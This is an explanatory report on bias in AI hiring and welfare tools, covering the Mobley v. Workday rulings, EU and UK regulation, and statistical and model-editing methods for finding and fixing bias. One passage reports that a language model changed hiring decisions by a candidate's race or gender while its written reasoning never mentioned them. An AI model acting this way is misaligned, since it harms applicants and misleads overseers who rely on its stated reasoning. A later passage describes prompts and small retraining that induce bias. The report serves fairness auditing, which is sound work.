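In California, a federal court is considering whether older discrimination laws apply to developers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. The company supplies hiring software to over 11,500 organisations, and Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there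 as a contractor.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday had not been considering Mobley for a job of its own, but Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the basis of that definition in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). She reasoned that rejecting applicants is a traditional function of employers, and that a company they delegate it to is their agent, whether it uses people or software.

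Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the supplier weren't an agent, apparently nobody would be liable.

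She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools did take part, according to Mobley, because they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Workday pointed to a 1993 case, *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. The appeals court reasoned that an employer facing damages will quickly correct its own staff. Lin replied that Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and that its customers allegedly don't have that kind of control over it. Under the 1993 ruling, a recruiter in California also doesn't have to pay damages under these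 laws for a biased tool, although she may still lose her job over it.

Lin rejected two of Mobley's other arguments. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened applicants but did not find them. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended the result, but his disparate impact claim remained.

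The agency ruling doesn't relieve employers of responsibility. Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to someone else. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warns employers that they cannot avoid responsibility for suppliers' mistakes either, and advises them to vet even products advertised as free of bias.

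### The later rulings

In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI. Applicants whom an employer screened out using its own criteria, such as a required licence, cannot join, because Workday's software then only applied those criteria, as a spreadsheet would.

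Many real rejections involve both the developer's model and the owner's choices. In the example at the start of this section, the applicants from group B lost interviews because the model scored them lower and because the company chose a strict threshold. Lin has not yet decided whether employers' preferences, rather than Workday's algorithms, caused any disparity.

In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that Workday could also be liable under California's own discrimination law. Workday argued that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed because California law makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Applicants who live outside California can use that law too, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California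 headquarters. Workday did not challenge that allegation, according to HR Dive.

No appeals court has yet ruled on these questions in the case. Workday wanted an immediate appeal on whether job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Two appeals courts in other parts of the country have said applicants can't. Lin refused in July because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

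### Who has the evidence?

The division between the two companies made it hard for the applicants to get evidence. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The test results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not control the applicant data because it had no right to get them from customers on demand.

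The applicants had also subpoenaed other organisations for data, and some told the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement. Lin then asked for reconsideration of whether Workday possessed the data, since it was stored on Workday's servers. In July the court decided that Workday did not possess the data, because its contracts barred it from freely opening customers' accounts.

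Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the yearly workforce reports it files with the government. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so those reports might show what it knew about disparities.

The ruling on bias tests gives developers a reason to keep their results secret. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend running bias tests under a lawyer's direction to protect the results from disclosure. A company may test more honestly if it knows the results won't be used against it. But if the developer also keeps the results from its customers, an owner could use a tool for years without learning what the developer found. Strydom advises employers to gather their own evidence that their screening is fair.

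### Workday's defence

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do. It says its software uses only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That answers the charge that the software uses those traits directly, but one plaintiff alleges that it treats signs of medical leave as a stand-in for disability.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin not to let the applicants sue as a class, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.

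If customers' settings vary as much as Workday says, a tool might be biased at one employer and not at another, and a single verdict for all applicants would be unfair to Workday. But Mobley alleges that many employers across many industries rejected him, with Workday as the common factor. If applicants had to sue each employer separately, each case would show only a small part of any such pattern. The hearing on the class action is on 9 March 2027.

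### Britain's complaint about developers

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that British law puts too much of the burden on owners. It concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these owners often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. Parliament's announcement of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that UK laws apply mainly once a system is in use, and that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones.

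The committee wants a new law requiring everyone in the supply chain to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before release.

The committee's description fits a small employer that rents software from a multinational, but it fits a large bank or government department less well, since either can negotiate terms and hire its own experts. Owners of any size are also better placed than developers to find bias that comes from their own thresholds and recruiters. Duties that depend on each organization's role make more sense than moving all the liability to the developer.

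*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government had two months to reply, and that ministers had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments. At a committee hearing in February, before the report came out, executives from Meta and Microsoft said they would welcome more consistent standards across countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Consistent standards would make compliance easier, but they could still leave most of the liability with owners.

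### Who must do what

| | Developer | Owner | Who is liable for a biased decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, from 2 December 2027 for new stand-alone high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and explain how in the instructions | Assign competent, trained reviewers with authority and support. Take on the developer's duties after rebranding or substantially modifying the system | The Act doesn't say, so existing EU and national laws decide |
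| **Colorado SB 26-189**, from 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks it | Document uses, training data and known limitations, and report important updates | Tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, correct wrong data and offer human review where commercially reasonable | Developer and owner, in proportion to fault. Contracts can't shift it |
| **US federal discrimination law**, as applied so far in *Mobley* | Avoid unlawful discrimination when its software does the employer's screening | Avoid unlawful discrimination, including through a supplier's tool | Developer, owner or both, but not the individual recruiter |
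| **UK committee's proposal**, with no government commitment | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm when designing the system, and get approval before releasing a high-risk one | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm when using the system, and tell people about it | Whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible |

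## How can developers find and fix bias after release?

The health-care program that predicted costs as a stand-in for need is the best-known case of a biased product that its developer helped to repair. Outside researchers found the bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied how the program chose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments.

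### A program with the wrong target

The researchers worked with a large American hospital and obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They also had the data used to calculate the scores and the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. Outsiders seldom get all of this data for a commercial product.

Researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score from an algorithm that forecast health costs. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The developer had left race out of the model, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because poverty, distrust and discrimination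 kept many of them from getting care. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients too low for how sick they were, even though it forecast their costs accurately.

The researchers then trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all patients' costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
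|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Having the model predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so an insurer that mainly wanted to save money might object.

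Doctors reviewed the program's recommendations but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which they don't name. The developer repeated the analysis on its own records of nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

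The researchers also offered other organisations free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Milliman (2020), another maker of risk scores, tested its own models for racial bias. But Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use. Even a fix that works in a test has no effect on patients until the developer releases it and the owners install it.

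### Pooling customers' results

A developer with many customers can pool their data to find a gap between groups that no customer could find alone. An employer with 40 applicants from each group can't tell whether the difference between selection rates of 30% and 21% is due to chance. Ten such employers together have 400 applicants from each group, slightly more than the 370 or so per group that a reasonable test needs.

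The developer has to compare groups within each employer before combining the results. Suppose one employer's tool recommends 40% of applicants from each group, and another's recommends 10% from each. If 800 people from group A apply to the first employer and 200 to the second, and group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 34% for A and 16% for B. That gap comes entirely from where people applied.

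Getting the data can be harder than analysing them. Workday's contracts, for example, barred it from freely accessing its customers' accounts. A developer could require each customer by contract to send it counts of applicants, recommendations and overrides by group, and later the job performance of the people hired. The developer would still not know how rejected applicants would have performed.

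Repeating the tests catches changes in the applicants or the software, but it also produces false alarms. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons a month and flags any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each month even when no bias exists. The developer should check an alarm against fresh data before changing the product. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn toolkit that tracks fairness measures in a running system.

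Developers can use complaints to decide what to test. One complaint about a career gap proves little, but similar complaints at five employers suggest that the developer should compare applications with and without a gap. Rejected applicants usually deal only with the employer and may not know who built the software, so the developer depends on its customers to pass complaints on. The developer can make this easier by giving recruiters a button that sends a disputed score, the software version and a short reason.

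### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the tester submits the same application twice, changing only the name, and checks whether the decision changes. This requires no customer data. Economists have long used this method on human employers, and Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used it on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave each model 24,024 pairs of made-up candidates for real job postings and had it answer yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate.

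When both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs, and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443. Without an effect of names, the two numbers should be about equal. The gap in interview rates is the difference between them divided by the number of pairs:

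(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. A developer that replaces the language model in its product may therefore reverse the bias unintentionally, so it has to repeat the test for every new version.

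The result also depends on what the model has to produce. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested were more willing to interview women than men. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that all five models asked to estimate salaries gave men more, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. If a hiring tool ranks candidates and suggests their pay, its developer has to test both outputs.

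Besides changing the names, Keita and colleagues used words such as "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. In a follow-up with identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions. Real résumés may contain such differences too, but a developer needs to know which cause of the gap to fix.

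The order of résumés can also mislead a tester. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias based on names in four models, but when a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. A tester who always put the man's résumé first could mistake this effect for a preference for men.

A paired test would also have missed the bias in the health-care program. Since race wasn't an input, changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. Paired tests detect whether a model's output changes with a name or another signal of group membership. To find a biased target, a developer has to compare real people's scores with a measure other than that target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

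### Updates, warnings and withdrawal

When a developer finds bias in a released product, owners are still making decisions with the old version. Before release, the developer should set the software to save its version number with every score, so that owners can later find the applicants who received faulty scores and reconsider them.

Before releasing a fix, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same saved applications and compare the results by group. The fix may help one group but harm another, or shift everyone's scores so that far more or fewer people pass an owner's existing threshold.

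A repair can take months, especially if it needs new data. In the meantime, the developer can warn owners about the affected jobs and groups and suggest a workaround, such as having recruiters read every application that scored low because of a career gap. If no workaround is practical, the developer should withdraw the feature or the whole product. Withdrawal can also do harm, since employers may return to reviewing applications unaided, with whatever prejudices their recruiters have. But developers also lose money when they withdraw a product, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to them.

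The EU's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, on "post-market monitoring", the developer must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that owners provide. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform owners. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. For hiring tools, the duty to take corrective action starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk requirements.

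The Act doesn't specify how large a gap between groups has to be before the developer must act. Teodorescu and colleagues criticise it for not naming a measurable standard of fairness. If two developers found the same impact ratio of 0.70, one could start a recall while the other recorded the result and carried on.

Technical standards could reduce that uncertainty. The European standards bodies have been drafting one, prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems. A finished standard could set out how developers should measure and document bias, but a single limit on bias for every use would be hard to defend, because the right measure of fairness depends on whom an error harms.

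### Sensitive data and the 2026 amendment

To compare results by ethnicity, a developer needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity. The GDPR treats ethnicity as especially sensitive, along with religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so testing for bias against women or older people is legally easier.

The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to owners of high-risk systems and to developers and owners of other AI systems. Its preamble explains that owners can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk. The permission already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for 2027.

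According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organisation may use the data only if this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. The organisation must pseudonymise the data, restrict access, keep them from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported in January that the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the strict necessity test.

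A paired test with invented names may be enough to find out whether names affect a hiring tool's scores. It can't establish whether real applicants from an ethnic minority get lower scores for other reasons, so the developer would have a stronger case for using real data to check this.

Because of the ban on sharing, an employer that holds applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a can't send the records to the developer. It could instead run the developer's test on its own computers and send back only totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify an individual. The deletion rule makes later checks harder, because a developer that has fixed one bias may have to collect data again to see whether it returns.

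Orrick notes that the amendment creates no obligation to test for bias. Owners, and developers of lower-risk systems, may now look for bias but don't have to. Developers of high-risk systems, however, have a separate duty under Article 10 to examine their data for bias and correct it.

### A new target or new weights

Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target, and they argue that developers can fix this kind of bias without new statistical techniques. The hard part is finding a better target. In a hiring tool, output or error counts could replace managers' ratings, but the developer's customers may measure these differently or not at all.

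Reweighting keeps the target but makes some training examples count for more than others. Each example gets a weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have a given group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually do. Suppose the developer's training records match the 2,000 applicants in the hiring example, with 400 qualified people in group A and 280 in group B. Half the records belong to each group, and 34% carry the label "qualified". Qualified people in A make up 20% of the records, so their weight is 0.50 × 0.34 ÷ 0.20 = 0.85.

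| | Records | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 400 | 0.85 | 340 |
| Group B, qualified | 280 | 1.21 | 340 |
| Group A, unqualified | 600 | 1.10 | 660 |
| Group B, unqualified | 720 | 0.92 | 660 |

In the weighted data, 34% of each group is qualified, so a model trained on it learns to rely less on membership in B, or on anything that merely indicates it, when predicting who is qualified. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished tool doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

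Reweighting makes sense if the difference in the records comes from prejudice or the collection method. If the difference is real, the new model will tend to overestimate group B and underestimate group A.

Even when prejudice is the cause, reweighting may not help the people whom prejudice harmed most. In the earlier variation on this example, managers had wrongly marked 120 qualified people in group B as unqualified. Reweighting gives more weight to the 280 whom managers correctly marked as qualified, but leaves the 120 labelled as unqualified. If many of the 120 had career breaks, the model will still learn that a career break is a bad sign.

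Reweighting doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, and a model that looks balanced in development may not stay balanced in use. Amsterdam reweighted the data for a welfare-fraud model but then found bias against different groups in a live pilot.

### Constraints and separate thresholds

A developer can also make fairness part of what the model optimises. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training sets a limit on the gap between groups, or adds a penalty for it:

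total cost = error rate + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, which sets how many extra errors to accept for a smaller gap. The tool in the hiring example makes 374 errors on 2,000 applicants (18.7%) and has a 9-point gap in selection rates. Suppose another model has a 20% error rate but a 3-point gap. The hiring tool has the lower total if λ is 0.1 (19.6 against 20.3), but the other model does if λ is 0.5 (21.5 against 23.2).

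The constraint addresses only the gap the developer chooses. A constraint that equalised true positive rates would change nothing in this example, because the tool already finds 60% of the qualified people in each group. And if a label is wrong because a manager underrated someone, the formula may count a correct decision about that person as an error.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the quickest fix because it doesn't require retraining. If the groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, lowering group B's threshold by about 0.28 standard deviations would raise its selection rate from 21% to 30%. But the software has to know each applicant's group, and two people with the same score can get different results because they belong to different groups.

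Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden American employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court might have to decide whether a résumé score counts as a test, but an employer who adjusted such scores by group would be taking a large risk. EU law allows more positive action, but in 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Separate thresholds for men and women would be at least as automatic as that rule, so they could be rejected for the same reason.

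Choosing a new target is usually legally safer because the same rule applies to everyone. Reweighting and constraints carry an intermediate legal risk. The finished tool can treat identical applications identically, but the developer used group membership to build it, and American courts have not settled how far that is allowed.

### Telling a language model to be fair

Many newer hiring tools rely on general-purpose language models, and developers can easily add a plain-language instruction to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests, the instructions reduced the gaps between groups almost to zero.

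The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared between the interview rates of Black and White candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they don't seem to be the cause.

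The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before deciding, but it came back when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a person who read it wouldn't have noticed the bias.

These results make other audits that found no gap less reassuring. Gao and colleagues gave each model only brief details of the job and the candidate. A model that showed no gap in that test might show one when an employer uses a long prompt and a strict quota. Developers should therefore test with the prompts their customers use.

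### Editing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that tracks race. They did the same for gender. They then moved every application to the midpoint along each direction:

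v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is the application's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups' average positions are 4 and 2, then b is 3, and every application ends up at 3.

Editing the models kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was an affiliation with a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students. Deleting names would not have removed that clue. On a general knowledge test, the edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

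The researchers edited only four models, all open ones whose internals anyone can download, and compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Most test applications came without a full job description. A developer that rents a closed model from another company can't make such edits itself. The amended AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access and help the developer needs to comply, which might give the developer some leverage over the supplier.

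Testing a model's internal activations can also find risks that its decisions don't reveal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The models approved both groups equally, but their activations differed by race, and the difference grew through most of the model. When the researchers amplified this difference at a sensitive point, they could reverse almost all decisions of some kinds. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found internal differences between groups where tests of the models' behaviour had found none.

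An internal difference harms an applicant only if it affects a decision, and amplifying it is an artificial test. But Tripathy and Buckmann also produced biased decisions by more ordinary means. They used a second language model to find prompts that didn't openly ask for bias but made the first model biased against applicants with Black-associated names. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's internal numbers, a tiny fraction of the total, had a similar effect. Customers who rewrite the prompt or retrain the model on their own records might introduce similar bias by accident, so a developer that allows such changes should give them a paired test to run after each one.

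## How can owners find and correct bias in daily use?

Some owners have never checked their AI systems for bias, although they hold the records of everyone who applied. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

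### What to record

For every application, the company in the hiring example should save the tool's score and recommendation, the threshold and software version in use, and the recruiter's decision and reason. It should later add the outcomes, such as an interview, a job offer and the new employee's first-year results. Darapaneni and colleagues call such a record "decision–action lineage" and trace it from the source data to a decision's effects and the feedback that follows. A company that saves only the final decision can't tell whether the tool or a recruiter rejected an applicant.

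The company should also save the data behind each score. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of someone who once had too much money to qualify for benefits but no longer does. If the municipality hasn't updated the record, its algorithm will still classify the person as ineligible. Staff who can see the data the algorithm used will find the error quickly and won't confuse it with bias in the model.

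From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require owners of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for checking a hiring tool, because the company won't know how its recruits have done for about a year.

### Finding out who is in which group

The simplest way to learn people's sex and ethnicity is to ask them. Many employers give applicants a voluntary form and store the answers where recruiters can't see them. Some people won't answer, and they may have fared differently from those who do.

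In the EU, the AI Act's new permission to process sensitive data also covers owners. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it applies only to biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This happens, for example, when an employer retrains its hiring tool on people the tool helped it hire.

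An owner that can't ask may be able to estimate. American regulators have done this with lenders, who generally can't ask borrowers about race except for mortgages. The usual method combines a person's surname with their address:

probability of group B = s × b ÷ [s × b + (1 − s) × a]

Here s is the share of people with that surname who belong to group B, b is the share of group B members who live in the applicant's area, and a is the same share for group A. Suppose 60% of people with the surname belong to B and the other 40% to A, and the area is home to 0.1% of B's members and 0.2% of A's. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is then 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.08), or 43%.

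Wrong estimates make a gap between groups look smaller. If one in five people in each estimated group really belongs to the other, the hiring tool's selection rates will appear to be 28.2% and 22.8% instead of 30% and 21%. The impact ratio will appear to be 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule will seem to pass. Estimating also doesn't avoid European law, since a guess about someone's ethnicity is probably sensitive data too.

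### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

To compare two selection rates, the owner divides the gap by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n for A + 1/n for B)]

In this formula, p is the selection rate for both groups together and n is the number of applicants in a group. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

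| Records | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | z | Plausible size of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 12 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.0 | B ahead by 9 points to A ahead by 29 |
| The company over three months | 75 of 250 | 53 of 250 | 2.3 | A ahead by 1 to 16 points |
| The company over a year | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 4.6 | A ahead by 5 to 13 points |

The recruiter's figures fit both a large bias against group B and a modest one against group A, so she can't conclude anything from them. For the full year, chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in a million.

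The owner can work out in advance how many applicants it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level, the number in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [rate A × (1 − rate A) + rate B × (1 − rate B)] ÷ (rate A − rate B)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% level and 0.84 the 80% chance. For rates of 30% and 21%, the formula gives 364 applicants from each group, and a more exact version gives 367. A company with 1,000 applicants a year from each group would have enough after about four and a half months. But if the true rates were 30% and 27%, it would need about 3,550 from each group, which would take three and a half years. A company that finds no significant gap should report the range of gaps consistent with its data instead of announcing that the tool is fair.

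Very large owners have the opposite problem, since even a small gap can produce a high z. With 100,000 applicants in each group, rates of 30% and 29% give a z of 4.9, higher than the hiring tool's, although the impact ratio is 0.97. A sensible trigger for an investigation therefore uses both numbers. The company might investigate whenever the ratio is below 0.80 and z is above 2, and also look into smaller gaps that persist for a year. It should set the trigger before it sees the results, or a manager who likes the tool will be tempted to explain away each bad quarter.

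The company's quarterly check would sometimes miss a real problem. With 250 applicants in each group, the check has about a 64% chance of producing a significant result when the true rates are 30% and 21%. The company should therefore also check the running total for the year. This produces some extra false alarms, but an investigation costs much less than a suspension.

### Is it the tool or the reviewers?

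Suppose recruiters accept all of the tool's recommendations and also rescue some people it rejected, 20 from group A and 5 from group B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters rescue | 20 of 700 (2.9%) | 5 of 790 (0.6%) | 0.22 |
| Invited to interview | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 215 of 1,000 (21.5%) | 0.67 |

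The middle row shows that, among people the tool rejected, recruiters were less than a quarter as likely to rescue someone from group B as someone from group A (z = 3.3). A manager who looked only at the top and bottom rows would think the recruiters had hardly affected the outcome, because the impact ratio fell by just 0.03.

If the company has saved the scores, it can check whether recruiters rescued more people from group A because more people in that group had only just missed the threshold. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, about 92 people from A and 79 from B fell short by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. That difference is far too small to explain why recruiters rescued 20 people from A and 5 from B.

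The next step is to read the reasons for the 25 overrides alongside the files of similar applicants whose rejections nobody overrode. If recruiters excused a missing certificate for people in group A but not group B, they have a bias of their own that would remain even if the tool were switched off.

The score may also influence recruiters when they accept a recommendation, and overrides don't show this. To measure that influence, the company could hide the score on a random sample of files. If recruiters then picked equally from both groups, the tool would be the more likely cause of the gap. If they still preferred group A, improving the tool wouldn't be enough. The company should also assign files to recruiters at random, so that no recruiter looks biased only because she got weaker candidates.

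### What happened to the people it turned away?

None of these comparisons tells the company how many good applicants it rejected, because it seldom learns how they would have done.

Interviewing a few rejected applicants chosen at random helps owners find bias. According to the company's records, 112 (14%) of the 790 group B applicants whom the tool rejected were qualified. If managers had underrated group B, as in the earlier variation on this example, the true number would be between 190 and 232 (24% to 29%). In interviews with 100 of the 790, the company would therefore expect to find about 14 qualified people if its records were right, and 24 to 29 if they were biased. Chance could easily move the 14 up or down by seven, but probably not by ten.

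That adds about two interviews a week. The interviewers shouldn't know the applicants' scores, and they should use something like a sample task rather than the same managers' opinions. If the company hires some of these people, it will also get performance records for applicants the tool would have excluded. Without those records, a retrained tool would learn only from people like those it already scores highly.

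Random sampling only partly solves the problem because it is often expensive or harmful. A lender would lose money on some of the loans it made to rejected borrowers. A benefits office would put many innocent claimants through unpleasant investigations, and no court could jail defendants at random to see whether it had been too lenient. In those cases, researchers can sometimes compare strict and lenient reviewers, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with bail judges.

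### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications is the best-documented case of an owner monitoring its own system. The city also developed the system, so it could see and change every part of it.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

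The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. It gave the model 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score, and the city sent those above 0.56 for investigation.

The training data had two weaknesses. The city admitted that labelling past cases "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of those cases also had that label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

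Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. How the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants compared depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
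| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

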